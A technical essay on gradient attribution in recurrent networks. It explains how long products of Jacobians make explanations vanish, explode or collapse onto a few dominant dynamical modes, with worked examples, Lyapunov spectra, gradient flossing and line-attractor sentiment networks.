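# Gradient attribution over long recurrent horizons and its collapse onto dominant dynamical modes

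## What gradient attribution measures and how it travels back through time

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network or other differentiable computation. Each input is scored by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, or by some quantity built from the derivative. Suppose a network rates how positive a film review is. The derivative with respect to the numbers that represent a word measures how much the rating would change if those numbers changed slightly. One forward run and one backward run give the scores for all the words. Blanking out the words one at a time requires a separate run for each, so the computation for a text of T words grows with T² instead of T, as Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

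Many computations repeat a step dozens or thousands of times between an input and the output. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is then a product of as many matrices. Long products like this shrink or blow up, and they tend to preserve only a few of the directions that went in, so explanations of quite different outputs can look alike.

### From the output back to an early input

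A recurrent computation carries a vector h, the hidden state, from one step to the next and combines it with a new input x each time:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1))

After T steps, a readout function g turns the last state into the output, y = g(h(T)). Differentiating y starts with unrolling the recurrence into T copies of F that share the same parameters, which gives an ordinary feedforward computation T layers deep. Backpropagation through time is the chain rule applied to this unrolled computation, starting from the output. According to the textbook chapter *Backpropagation Through Time* in Dive into Deep Learning, a text of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) requires over a thousand matrix products to get from the first input to the output, and another thousand to compute the gradient.

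Now let x(k), an early input, change slightly. The state h(k) changes by B(k) times that amount, where B(k) is the matrix of partial derivatives of h(k) with respect to x(k). A matrix of this kind is a Jacobian. Each later step multiplies the change by its own Jacobian, J(t) = ∂h(t)/∂h(t−1). At the end, y changes by the dot product of whatever is left with r, the gradient of g at h(T). The same chain from the other end gives the attribution of x(k):

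∂y/∂x(k) = B(k)ᵀ J(k+1)ᵀ J(k+2)ᵀ ⋯ J(T)ᵀ r

The calculation starts with r, multiplies it by the transposed Jacobians from last to first, and finishes with the input Jacobian. The number of J's, T − k, is the horizon. The choice of output affects only r, so the explanation of a second output from the same final state uses a different r but the same matrices.

The steps are moments in time in a weather model, a robot simulator or a network that processes a sentence word by word, but they can also be layers. The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, form a chain of steps, each with its own weights, while a looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly. A language model that writes text forms another kind of loop because it takes its own earlier words as input, but picking a word is a discrete choice and has no useful derivative.

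### One small matrix

In a simple example, a linear recurrence updates a state of two numbers, and its Jacobian at every step is the matrix A with rows (0.7, 1.2) and (0, 0.2). An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A rescales (1, 0) by 0.7 and (12, −5) by 0.2. Both factors are below one, so multiplying by A repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector.

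Singular values measure how much a single multiplication can stretch or shrink a vector. A turns (4, 7) into (11.2, 1.4), which is 1.4 times as long, and (7, −4) into (0.1, −0.8), which is a tenth as long. No direction stretches more than the first or shrinks more than the second, so the singular values of A are 1.4 and 0.1. The two input directions are at right angles, and so are the two output directions.

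So one singular value is above one although both eigenvalues are below it, because A is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not at right angles. The gradient used for attribution can therefore grow before it decays. A readout gradient of (1, 0), sent back through Aᵀ, has length 1.39 after one step, 1.19 after two and 0.87 after three, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. With one fixed matrix, eigenvalues below one guarantee this eventual decay. When the Jacobian changes from step to step, as it does in nearly every nonlinear network, the eigenvalues of the single steps guarantee rather little, so we need the singular values of the whole product.

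### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Researchers first encountered this product as an obstacle to training. In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) traced the error signal back along the paths of an unrolled network. Each path contributes a product of weights and activation function slopes, and this product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. Training usually starts with small weights, so the product is tiny at first.

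*Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) later gave an account in English. The logistic sigmoid, a common activation function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so every factor is below one as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. Much larger weights do not help, because they push the units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it scales up recent and distant contributions alike. In one test, a network had to repeat the first symbol of a sequence at its end. Real-time recurrent learning, a conventional gradient method, succeeded in at most 78% of runs with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten.

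Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) argued in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen weights, because there is a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and holding on to information for a long time. To hold information against noise, the state has to stay in a region where nearby states converge. The Jacobians in that region shrink small changes, and therefore shrink the gradient too. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, again traces the difficulty to the product of Jacobians.

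The usually quoted conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients come from *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012). In a linear network, every Jacobian equals the recurrent weight matrix W. The readout gradient can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of Wᵀ, r = c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + ⋯. After l steps backwards, each term becomes cᵢλᵢˡqᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of qᵢ, and the term with the largest |λᵢ| comes to dominate the others unless its coefficient is zero. The gradient therefore vanishes if the largest |λᵢ| is below one, and can explode only if it is above one. For a nonlinear network whose activation function has slope at most γ, Pascanu and colleagues replace the threshold of one with 1/γ, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic sigmoid.

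The nonlinear version of the eigenvalue condition does not quite follow from its proof. The proof bounds the norm of each Jacobian by γ times the norm of W, which is W's largest singular value and can be far larger than any eigenvalue. Let W have rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Both eigenvalues are zero, so the condition implies that the gradient of a tanh network must vanish. But if the inputs keep the first unit near zero, where tanh has slope 1, and saturate the second, where the slope is almost 0, the Jacobian is close to the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A gradient along the first unit then doubles at every step. The familiar condition is therefore a rule of thumb, and replacing "eigenvalue" with "singular value" makes it correct.

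### Training a network and explaining one

As Pascanu and colleagues note, the same product of Jacobians is a factor in the gradient with respect to the inputs. Because training and attribution share this algebra, it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing.

Vanishing contributions from distant steps are a failure in training, because they prevent it from discovering that an early input could be useful with different weights. An explanation takes the weights as fixed, so a vanishing score may be correct. Hochreiter explains in the introduction that an input from long ago usually has very little influence on the present state of a randomly chosen network, and that backpropagation therefore does not identify it as responsible for the output. An attribution near zero accurately describes that weak influence.

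The usual remedy for exploding gradients is to rescale the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. This stabilizes training, but it doesn't change how well the gradient explains the output, because it multiplies every input's score by the same constant.

Is a vanished gradient always a true account of the trained network, then? Pascanu and colleagues come close to saying so: if the product goes to zero, the later state does not depend on the earlier one, and changing the earlier one leaves the later one as it was. They add that this holds in a neighbourhood of the earlier state, and the qualification carries a lot of weight. Consider a network with a single unit,

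h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t+1)),

which starts at zero, receives a first input of 1 and after that only zeros. The state settles at about 0.96. Ten steps after the first input, the derivative of the state with respect to that input is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Yet a first input of −1 would have led to a state of −0.96. The first input settled the outcome entirely, and its gradient is practically zero. This is the trade-off of Bengio and colleagues in miniature: the more firmly the network stores the sign of the input, the smaller the gradient becomes.

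### Small changes and real ones

A derivative measures how sensitive the output is to an infinitesimal change in an input, whereas an intervention removes the input or changes it by a finite amount and measures the effect on the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the corresponding scores local and global, and illustrate them with two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the local scores, 1.05 and 10. Someone who invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and wants to know how much each contributed to the final capital, needs the global scores, $105,000 and $10,000. The two kinds of score rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model is linear. Common gradient attribution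 methods differ mostly in how they try to get from local scores to global ones.

The plain gradient method scores inputs using the derivatives alone. Arras and colleagues square the derivatives and add them up over the numbers that represent a word, which also discards the sign. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) identifies the result as a first-order Taylor attribution with zero as the baseline. The multiplication can make a large difference. Arras and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to add two numbers placed somewhere in a sequence, and the scores from gradient times input correlated perfectly with the two numbers. The plain gradient did so badly that they left it out of the results, as one would expect, since the derivative of a sum with respect to each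 term is 1 whatever the terms are. In the one-unit network above, though, both methods give the first input a score close to zero.

Integrated gradients average the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input, often zero, to the actual input, then multiply that average by the difference between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method for functions that rise and then go flat, where the gradient at the input is zero even though the output differs from its baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the baseline, a property they call completeness. They also argued that only this method satisfies certain axioms. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution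 Method*, give sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy.

For the one-unit network, completeness implies that the first input's score is 0.96. But nearly all of the change happens in the first half per cent of the path, so an average over a hundred evenly spaced midpoints gives about 0.03. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 evaluations as the working range. That may be enough for an image classifier, but in a long recurrence the whole transition can fall between two neighbouring points.

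Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value and splits it among the units one layer down in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the split layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended it to recurrent networks with gates, units that multiply a signal to let it through or block it. Their rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of relevance propagation equals gradient times input, except that the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each nonlinearity. Relevance therefore still travels back through a long product, but with different factors. In the one-unit network it gives the first input the full 0.96. This is little evidence in the method's favor, since with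 one unit and no later inputs all the relevance must go to the first input. In larger networks, some of the rules have serious defects.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal activation for another. If M is the output score, a the activation and δ the change, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a) and the gradient estimate is ∇M · δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error in a Taylor series whose leading term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the language models they tested, most of this curvature came from the network downstream of the activation. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the activation itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Over a long horizon, much of the network's computation is downstream of an early input, so if this finding carries over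 to recurrent computations, gradients are least reliable for early inputs.

Adding the second-order term cut the error by up to 82% in one of the larger models. It would not help with the one-unit network, where both the first and second derivatives have vanished. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that the same failure occurs in transformers, where a gradient at a single point underestimates an intervention's effect if the surface is locally flat, and that averaging gradients along a path mitigates this.

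How often gradients mislead seems to depend on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared gradient estimates with real interventions in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The estimates tracked the interventions closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, although both models generate their actions with transformers trained on the same kind of objective.

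## Why long products of Jacobians keep only a few directions

To see what a long chain of Jacobians does to a gradient, multiply the chain out into one matrix. For an early state h(k), a late state h(T) and a horizon of n = T − k steps, let

P = J(T) J(T−1) ⋯ J(k+1)

The gradient at the early state is Pᵀr, and a last factor B(k)ᵀ turns it into scores for the input x(k). Like any matrix, P has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ⋯, each with an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. A small change in h(k) along vᵢ arrives in h(T) as a change along uᵢ that is σᵢ times as long. In terms of these directions, the gradient is

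Pᵀr = σ₁(u₁·r)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·r)v₂ + ⋯

The choice of output enters only through the coefficients uᵢ·r. Now suppose that the singular values grow or shrink at steady exponential rates, so that σᵢ is roughly exp(λᵢn). The ratio of the second term to the first is then

[(u₂·r)/(u₁·r)] · exp(−n(λ₁ − λ₂))

The bracket does not grow systematically with n, but the exponential goes to zero whenever λ₁ is larger than λ₂. Over a long enough horizon, the gradient therefore becomes a multiple of v₁ for practically any output. The output affects the gradient only through the number u₁·r, which sets its length and sign.

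Once the gradients of two outputs are parallel at some step, the remaining Jacobians keep them parallel, so the two outputs' scores for all earlier inputs differ only by one common factor. After normalization, their heat maps over the opening of a text would look the same, or have reversed colors if the factor is negative.

### Oseledets' theorem and how to compute the rates

The argument assumed steady exponential rates. In a linear network with one fixed matrix, these are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' absolute values. In a nonlinear network the Jacobian changes at every step, but Valery Oseledets proved in 1968 that the product still has steady rates under mild conditions. Once the system has run long enough for its statistics to settle, the average logarithmic growth rate of each singular value converges to a limit, called a Lyapunov exponent, for almost every starting state. If the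 system is ergodic, meaning that a single long run visits all of its typical behavior, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state.

As n grows, the matrix (PᵀP)^(1/2n) converges, and the logarithms of its eigenvalues are the exponents λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ⋯. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) uses this spectrum to check whether a learned model has the same dynamics as the system it imitates. A model can forecast well for a while and still have the wrong spectrum, so two models with equally good short forecasts could give quite different attributions over long horizons.

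The eigenvectors of PᵀP are the input directions vᵢ, so these converge too, as long as the exponents differ. If we fix an early input and explain later and later outputs, the direction of the gradient converges. The output directions uᵢ do not converge and keep turning as the state moves.

Most recurrent networks receive inputs, which change the Jacobians. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) explain that the theory extends to inputs from a stationary distribution. The exponents then depend on the statistics of the inputs but not on the particular sequence. Exponents computed from a forward run also describe the gradient, because the gradient uses the transpose of the same Jacobian product, which has the same singular values.

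Computing singular values directly from the product of the Jacobians fails numerically, because the columns of the product soon align with the same direction and rounding errors swamp the other directions. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) use the standard solution in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*. They multiply a set of perpendicular unit vectors by the Jacobians for a few steps. Before the vectors align too closely, they use a QR decomposition to factor the result into a new perpendicular set Q, which replaces the old vectors, and a triangular matrix R. Each diagonal entry of R is the amount one vector has stretched, after subtracting the part that lies along the vectors before it. The average logarithm of that entry per step is the corresponding Lyapunov exponent.

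Computing the Lyapunov exponents is fast enough to do routinely. Vogt and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and computed its exponents from ten sequences of 100 steps. The estimates had nearly stopped changing by the end of the sequences, and the computation took about 4% as long as training.

### Collapse is different from decay and explosion

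One example is a linear network with two units that do not interact. At every step, the first unit keeps 0.99 of its value and the second keeps 0.90. One output is the sum of the units, with weights r = (1, 1), and another is their difference, with r = (1, −1). The outputs' gradients start at right angles. After n steps back, they are (0.99ⁿ, 0.90ⁿ) and (0.99ⁿ, −0.90ⁿ).

| Steps back | Angle between the two gradients | Length relative to the start |
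|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 100% |
| 10 | 42° | 69% |
| 50 | 1° | 43% |

After 50 steps, both gradients have almost half their original length but are practically the same vector. The exponents are −0.010 and −0.105, and the 0.095 gap between them determines the speed of the collapse.

If both units instead keep 0.90 of their value at each step, the gradients shrink to about 0.5% of their original length after 50 steps, but the angle between them is still 90°. The gradients decay without collapsing onto one direction because collapse depends on the gaps between the exponents, while decay and explosion depend on their level. Multiplying every Jacobian by the same constant shifts all the exponents equally, so it can turn decay into explosion without changing any angle.

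*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Hess, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that scales down every Jacobian by the same factor. At each step of training, the method replaces the network's state with a mixture of that state and a target inferred from the data. If the target has weight α, each Jacobian is multiplied by 1 − α, and a product of n Jacobians by (1 − α)ⁿ. The paper proves that a suitable α keeps the norm of the product bounded over any horizon. But the factor cancels in the ratio σ₂/σ₁, so the method can affect collapse only by changing which states the network visits.

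For the same reason, a stable norm is weak evidence that an explanation is specific to its output. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) reports a trained network that reads images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, in scrambled order. The norm of its Jacobian product changed by only about 6% over 783 steps. This stability avoids vanishing and exploding gradients, but the norm would be just as stable with one surviving direction as with a hundred.

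Directional collapse needs its own test. We can choose outputs whose gradients at the last state point in clearly different directions, backpropagate each gradient, and measure the angle between them at increasing distances. Opposite directions count as collapsed, since they differ only in sign. Two outputs with similar readouts will have similar attributions at any distance, which is why the gradients need to start in different directions. Using random vectors in place of the readouts avoids this problem. If the dominant mode is the cause, the tangent of the angle should eventually shrink at the rate λ₁ − λ₂ given by the QR method. If attributions look alike from the start, or converge at an unrelated rate, we should look for another cause.

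To find out whether the collapsed attribution is wrong, we have to push the early state a realistic distance along one of the lost directions and rerun the network. If the output of interest hardly changes, omitting that direction was correct, but if it changes a lot, the gradient failed to capture the direction's effect, as in the saturated one-unit network of the previous section.

### The dominant direction of the attribution is not where the state ends up

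In the example above, the input and output directions coincide because the matrix is diagonal, but they can be very different in a non-normal matrix. If the second unit also feeds into the first with weight 1, the matrix has rows (0.99, 1) and (0, 0.90). Its eigenvalues are still 0.99 and 0.90, so its exponents are unchanged.

The gradient can grow before it decays, as with the non-normal matrix of the previous section. The largest singular value of the product peaks at about 7.9 near step 25, is still about 6.7 after 50 steps, and falls below one only at about step 240.

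Almost any starting state ends up along (1, 0), the matrix's leading right eigenvector. The gradients of both outputs instead line up with the leading left eigenvector (the leading eigenvector of the transpose), which is (0.09, 1), 85° away. A small push to the second unit changes the first unit by about 6.7 after 50 steps, while the same push to the first unit changes it by 0.6. The second unit's larger attribution is therefore correct, because a push there matters most, even though the effect shows up in the first unit.

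The collapse is also much faster than in the diagonal case, with the two gradients less than 1° apart after ten steps instead of 42°. The gap between the exponents determines only the long-run rate of collapse, and in a non-normal network most of the collapse can happen before that rate applies.

We can't find the dominant mode of an attribution by looking at where the hidden states vary most, which is what principal component analysis does. Clark explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) that a chaotic nonlinear random network has the same covariance of activity, and therefore the same principal components, as a linear network with the same connections and added noise. But the linear network is stable, with a negative largest Lyapunov exponent, so small changes die out in it, while they grow in the chaotic network.

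### How many directions survive in a large network

A network with a thousand units has a thousand Lyapunov exponents, and the gap between the top two may be tiny, so collapse is less certain than two-unit examples suggest. Engelken and colleagues computed the full spectrum for networks of tanh units with random connections, whose strengths had a standard deviation of g/√N, where N is the number of units. Large networks of this kind are silent for g below one and chaotic above it.

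The main result was that the shape of the spectrum does not depend on network size. The exponents of networks of different sizes follow the same curve when plotted against their rank divided by N. The number of positive exponents therefore grows in proportion to N, and so does the dimension of the attractor, the set of states on which the network settles. Engelken and colleagues estimated this dimension by counting how many exponents, added from the largest down, it takes for the sum to fall to zero. In the standard continuous-time network, the dimension never exceeded 10% of N, so the activity of a thousand units occupies at most a hundred dimensions.

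An attribution depends only on the ratios between singular values, whereas the attractor dimension depends on whether growth in some directions makes up for shrinkage in others. The attractor dimension therefore does not directly measure how many directions an attribution keeps. But the Lyapunov spectrum has the same shape at every network size, which supports an inference that Engelken and colleagues do not draw. If the same curve contains more exponents, neighboring exponents must lie closer together. The gaps shrink roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of units, so large random networks should keep many directions for a long time.

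For networks that update in discrete steps, just above the onset of chaos, they give the approximation

λᵢ ≈ λ₁ + ½ log(1 − i/N)

The largest exponents are then about 1/(2N) apart, where N is the number of units. In a network of 1,000 units, the second direction would take about 2,000 steps to fall to 37% of the strength of the first. After 50 steps, about 39 directions would still be above 37%, compared with about four in a network of 100 units.

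Results from random matrix theory are consistent with this. Liu, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, studied products of M independent Gaussian matrices of size N × N. The singular values have the same local statistics as those of a single large random matrix when M is much smaller than N, but fluctuate independently when M is much larger than N. *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems* (2018) explains that they become independent once neighboring Lyapunov exponents are far enough apart to stop overlapping. *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices* (2025) reports that Gu and Liu found a similar transition for matrices cut out of larger unitary ones, so it isn't limited to Gaussian matrices. Single directions therefore seem to stand out once the horizon is comparable to the width of the network.

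Real networks violate the assumption of independence because they reuse the same weights and their states change gradually. *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (2026) stresses that the distribution of Jacobians at one moment does not determine how their product behaves. Training can also open large gaps between Lyapunov exponents that a random network lacks. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network of 200 units to produce a sine wave. Afterwards, its largest exponent was zero and all the others were negative. The surviving direction runs along the cycle, so the only lasting effect of a small disturbance is to shift the wave's timing slightly. A gradient from many cycles later would collapse completely, and that collapse would accurately reflect the network's dynamics.

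Strong, fluctuating input instead pushed all the exponents toward the same negative value when the connection strength was held fixed. The input drives most units onto the flat parts of tanh, leaving the leak term, which makes every unit decay at the same rate. I expect attributions in such a network to fade quickly without becoming parallel.

A common summary of the whole spectrum is the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. From the definition of the exponents,

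σ₁/σ_N ≈ exp(λ₁n)/exp(λ_N n) = exp(n(λ₁ − λ_N))

which is about 117 for the diagonal example after 50 steps. An appendix in Engelken and colleagues' paper prints the number of steps as a factor in front of the exponential instead, which would give 55. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, has it in the exponent, and found a good match with products computed at 256 bits per number.

Replacing λ_N with λ_m in the same formula gives the strength of the first direction relative to the m-th. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the m-th direction is lost to rounding error once n(λ₁ − λ_m) exceeds about 16. Rescaling the gradient cannot recover that direction, although it can correct a gradient that has only shrunk.

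### When attributions escape the collapse

The derivation requires a gap between exponents, a readout that depends on the leading direction, and a single route through the recurrence. If any of these conditions fails, explanations of different outputs can stay different.

The most obvious way to avoid this collapse is for the leading exponents to be equal. A pair of complex eigenvalues, for example, rotates the state within a plane, and neither direction in that plane dominates. But equal exponents are not sufficient. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has two exponents of zero, yet it turns the gradients of our two outputs from 90° apart to about 1° apart in ten steps. The singular values of its nth power separate only as a power of n, which is too slow to change the exponents but can still make an explanation useless.

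An orthogonal recurrent matrix avoids this collapse because it preserves all lengths and angles, but the protection is exact only in a linear network. With tanh units, the Jacobian also contains each unit's slope, which varies across units and over time. In Engelken's experiments, networks that started with orthogonal weights still failed to learn one task at delays of 40 steps or more, much like networks with ordinary random weights.

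A readout can also miss the leading direction. In the diagonal example, an output that reads only the second unit has a gradient of (0, 0.90ⁿ), which has no component along the first unit at any n. But if the readout gives the first unit even a weight of 0.01, the gradient's first component becomes as large as its second after about 48 steps.

We can deliberately avoid this collapse by explaining the difference between two outputs rather than each output separately. The leading terms of our two gradients are equal, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves (0, 2 × 0.90ⁿ). After 50 steps, the length of this vector is 0.01, compared with 0.6 for each gradient alone. The subtraction recovers the distinction between the outputs, and the result is small because early changes can barely affect that distinction.

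Some architectures let information bypass the recurrence. If an attention mechanism reads an old state directly, or the readout averages over all the states, the gradient is a sum over several paths and the shortest one may dominate. The leak in a continuous-time network is a milder bypass because it copies part of each state unchanged into the next. Engelken and colleagues found that strong connections drove the lowest Lyapunov exponents far down in networks without a leak, as more units saturated, but that the exponents levelled off at the leak rate in networks with one.

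### Chaotic networks and exploding scores

A chaotic network has at least one positive exponent. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved how the Jacobian product behaves in the common recurrent architectures, including those with gates. If the network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the product vanishes exponentially and the training gradients stay bounded. If it converges to a chaotic attractor, the product grows exponentially for almost every starting state, and the training gradients diverge. In quasi-periodic networks, which combine rhythms that never quite repeat, the product may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

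In the chaotic case, the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive. This exponent is the average logarithmic growth rate of the Jacobian product's norm, so the norm grows exponentially. Oseledets' theorem extends this result from one orbit to almost every starting state that leads to the same attractor. Because the proof uses only the largest exponent, it shows that gradients explode but doesn't show whether their directions collapse. A large chaotic network with many similar positive exponents could have exploding gradients that still differ from output to output.

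An exploded score is correct for a small enough change, but over long horizons that change must be unrealistically small. Mikhaeil and colleagues also studied temperature measurements from a weather station in Jena, Germany, whose largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.017 per step. At that rate, a small change doubles every 41 steps and grows by a factor of about 24 million over 1,000 steps. For a change of a thousandth of the normal temperature range, the gradient would predict an effect 24,000 times that range. The same growth makes gradients through chaotic simulators very noisy.

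Their remedy during training is to reset the network's state at intervals to a value inferred from the data, which cuts the chain of Jacobians. They set the interval to the doubling time, ln 2/λ₁. For the Jena data and two standard chaotic systems, the best interval was close to this value. Clipping the gradient instead gave much worse results, even for gated networks.

The resets and the state mixing that Hess and colleagues use both stop when training ends, so they do not help explain the finished network. A network that has learned a chaotic system correctly must be chaotic itself, so its attributions explode over long horizons.

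### Gradient flossing

Engelken proposed gradient flossing, which changes the exponents directly. It adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squares of the largest few exponents, which pushes them toward zero. The gradient of this sum would itself vanish or explode if it passed through the raw Jacobian product, so the method differentiates through the QR procedure. Bringing several exponents to zero counters both decay and explosion along their directions. It also closes the gaps between these exponents, which counters collapse.

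The tests used networks of 80 units and tasks with an adjustable delay. In one task, the network had to repeat a number from some steps earlier. Ordinary training became unreliable beyond a delay of 20, whereas networks flossed beforehand learned reliably at 40. In a harder task, the network had to report whether two earlier inputs differed, one of them twice as far back as the other. Ordinary networks performed at chance once the longer delay reached 40. At 70, flossing before training was no longer enough, but flossing again during training gave an accuracy above 80%.

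Several details suggest that the number of surviving directions mattered as well as the length of the gradient. Longer delays required flossing more exponents. Each round of flossing raised the 20th and 40th singular values of the weight gradient sharply but the first only slightly, so the effective rank of the updates increased. Controlling the Jacobians of single steps did not produce the same improvement. In a third task, the largest exponent of the successful flossed networks was about −0.2 · exp(−0.03d) for a delay of d steps. The same curve fitted the tenth exponent, so at least ten directions must have been almost equally strong. Engelken cautions that these tasks confound delay with memory load, because the network must keep every input that arrives during the delay.

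Engelken also compared the gradient at the initial state with the direction in which small changes grow fastest on average. The overlap between the two rose at about the time a network's accuracy rose above chance, with or without flossing. Alignment with a dominant direction can therefore accompany learning a task and is not in itself a sign of failure. The comparison is approximate because, in a non-normal network, the direction of fastest growth can be far from the one on which gradients converge.

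Flossing took about 2% of the training time in one experiment, but it had to stop before training ended. When Engelken continued it throughout training, accuracy fell to nearly chance after every round of flossing, then recovered, but never reached 100%. This is probably because the task needs some units to operate in the nonlinear range of tanh, which conflicts with keeping the exponents near zero.

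That result also shows why flossing cannot fix the attributions of an existing network. Flossing changes the weights, and therefore what the network computes. If a network already in use gives the same attribution for every output, we could floss a copy and get more varied attributions, but they would explain the copy rather than the original network.

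## Sentiment networks, where the dominant mode is most of the mechanism

A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative has to carry one number, the balance of the evidence so far, from the first word to the last. If it stores that number along a single slow direction, gradients from the end of the review will collapse onto that direction, but the resulting attribution may still be nearly right. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that trained networks mostly work this way.

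They studied plain, or "vanilla", recurrent networks and three gated kinds: the LSTM (long short-term memory), the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the UGRNN (update gate recurrent network). They trained each kind on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, on 500,000 Yelp reviews, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

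### From fixed points to eigenmodes

When this LSTM processed 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. Before training, the states varied along many more dimensions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero. Starting from states that occur in real reviews, they adjusted h to minimize the squared distance between h and F(h, 0). They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a one-dimensional curve. With zero input, the network's state almost stopped changing within a few steps from every starting point they tried, so the network is usually close to a fixed point.

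Near a fixed point h\*, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the network into a linear one. If Δh is the distance from h\*, then

Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + B x(t)

where J and B are the recurrent and input Jacobians at h\* with zero input. A word x that comes k steps before the end therefore changes the final state by JᵏBx, which is a sum over the eigenmodes of J:

JᵏBx = λ₁ᵏ(ℓ₁·Bx)e₁ + λ₂ᵏ(ℓ₂·Bx)e₂ + ⋯

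Here eᵢ is a right eigenvector and ℓᵢ is the matching left eigenvector. The product ℓᵢ·Bx measures how strongly the word excites mode i, λᵢᵏ is the fraction of that excitation that remains after k steps, and eᵢ is the direction of the remaining effect.

A mode with eigenvalue λ decays to 37% of its strength over its time constant, which is 1/|ln|λ|| steps. The LSTM's slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest had shorter ones. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that distance, the slowest mode retains 84% of a word's effect and the next two retain 17% each, about a fifth as much. When the gradient is traced back from the end of an average review to its start, its collapse onto the slowest mode is therefore well advanced but incomplete.

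### A line that stores one number

The curve of fixed points is called a line attractor. A state off the curve quickly returns to it, while a state on it stays roughly where it is, so the position along the curve can store a number. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out, however, that a curve of slow points is not an attractor in the strict mathematical sense.

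In the sentiment networks, the stored number is a running total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues picked out positive, negative and neutral words with a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one fixed weight per word and ignores word order. ℓ₁·Bx had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words. The direction e₁ ran along the curve, which was aligned with the readout. A word like "great" therefore moves the state toward one end of the curve, and the state stays at its new position until more evidence comes in.

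To get an attribution from this, multiply the final state's change by the readout gradient r and keep only the first mode. The score of a word is then

λ₁ᵏ(r·e₁)(ℓ₁·Bx)

Over an average review, λ₁ᵏ only varies between about 0.84 and 1, so a word's score barely depends on its position. The one-mode attribution is therefore a bag-of-words explanation, and it is nearly right because the network itself behaves much like a bag-of-words model. On Yelp, the bag-of-words classifier got 93.4% of the reviews right, compared with 95.0% to 95.8% for the three gated networks.

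Collapse also doesn't make outputs harder to distinguish here, because the network has only one output. The explanation for "negative" is the explanation for "positive" with the sign reversed, and their gradients are parallel even without collapse.

Networks that sort text into more than two classes can need more than one slow mode. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained similar networks to sort texts into topics. With three topics, the fixed points filled a triangle and two modes lasted about as long as a document. With four topics, there were three such modes. In general, a network must store N − 1 numbers for N topics, because only the topics' relative scores matter. Networks that predicted one to five stars had two slow modes, even though ratings lie on a single scale. An attribution restricted to one mode would therefore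 be wrong for all of these networks.

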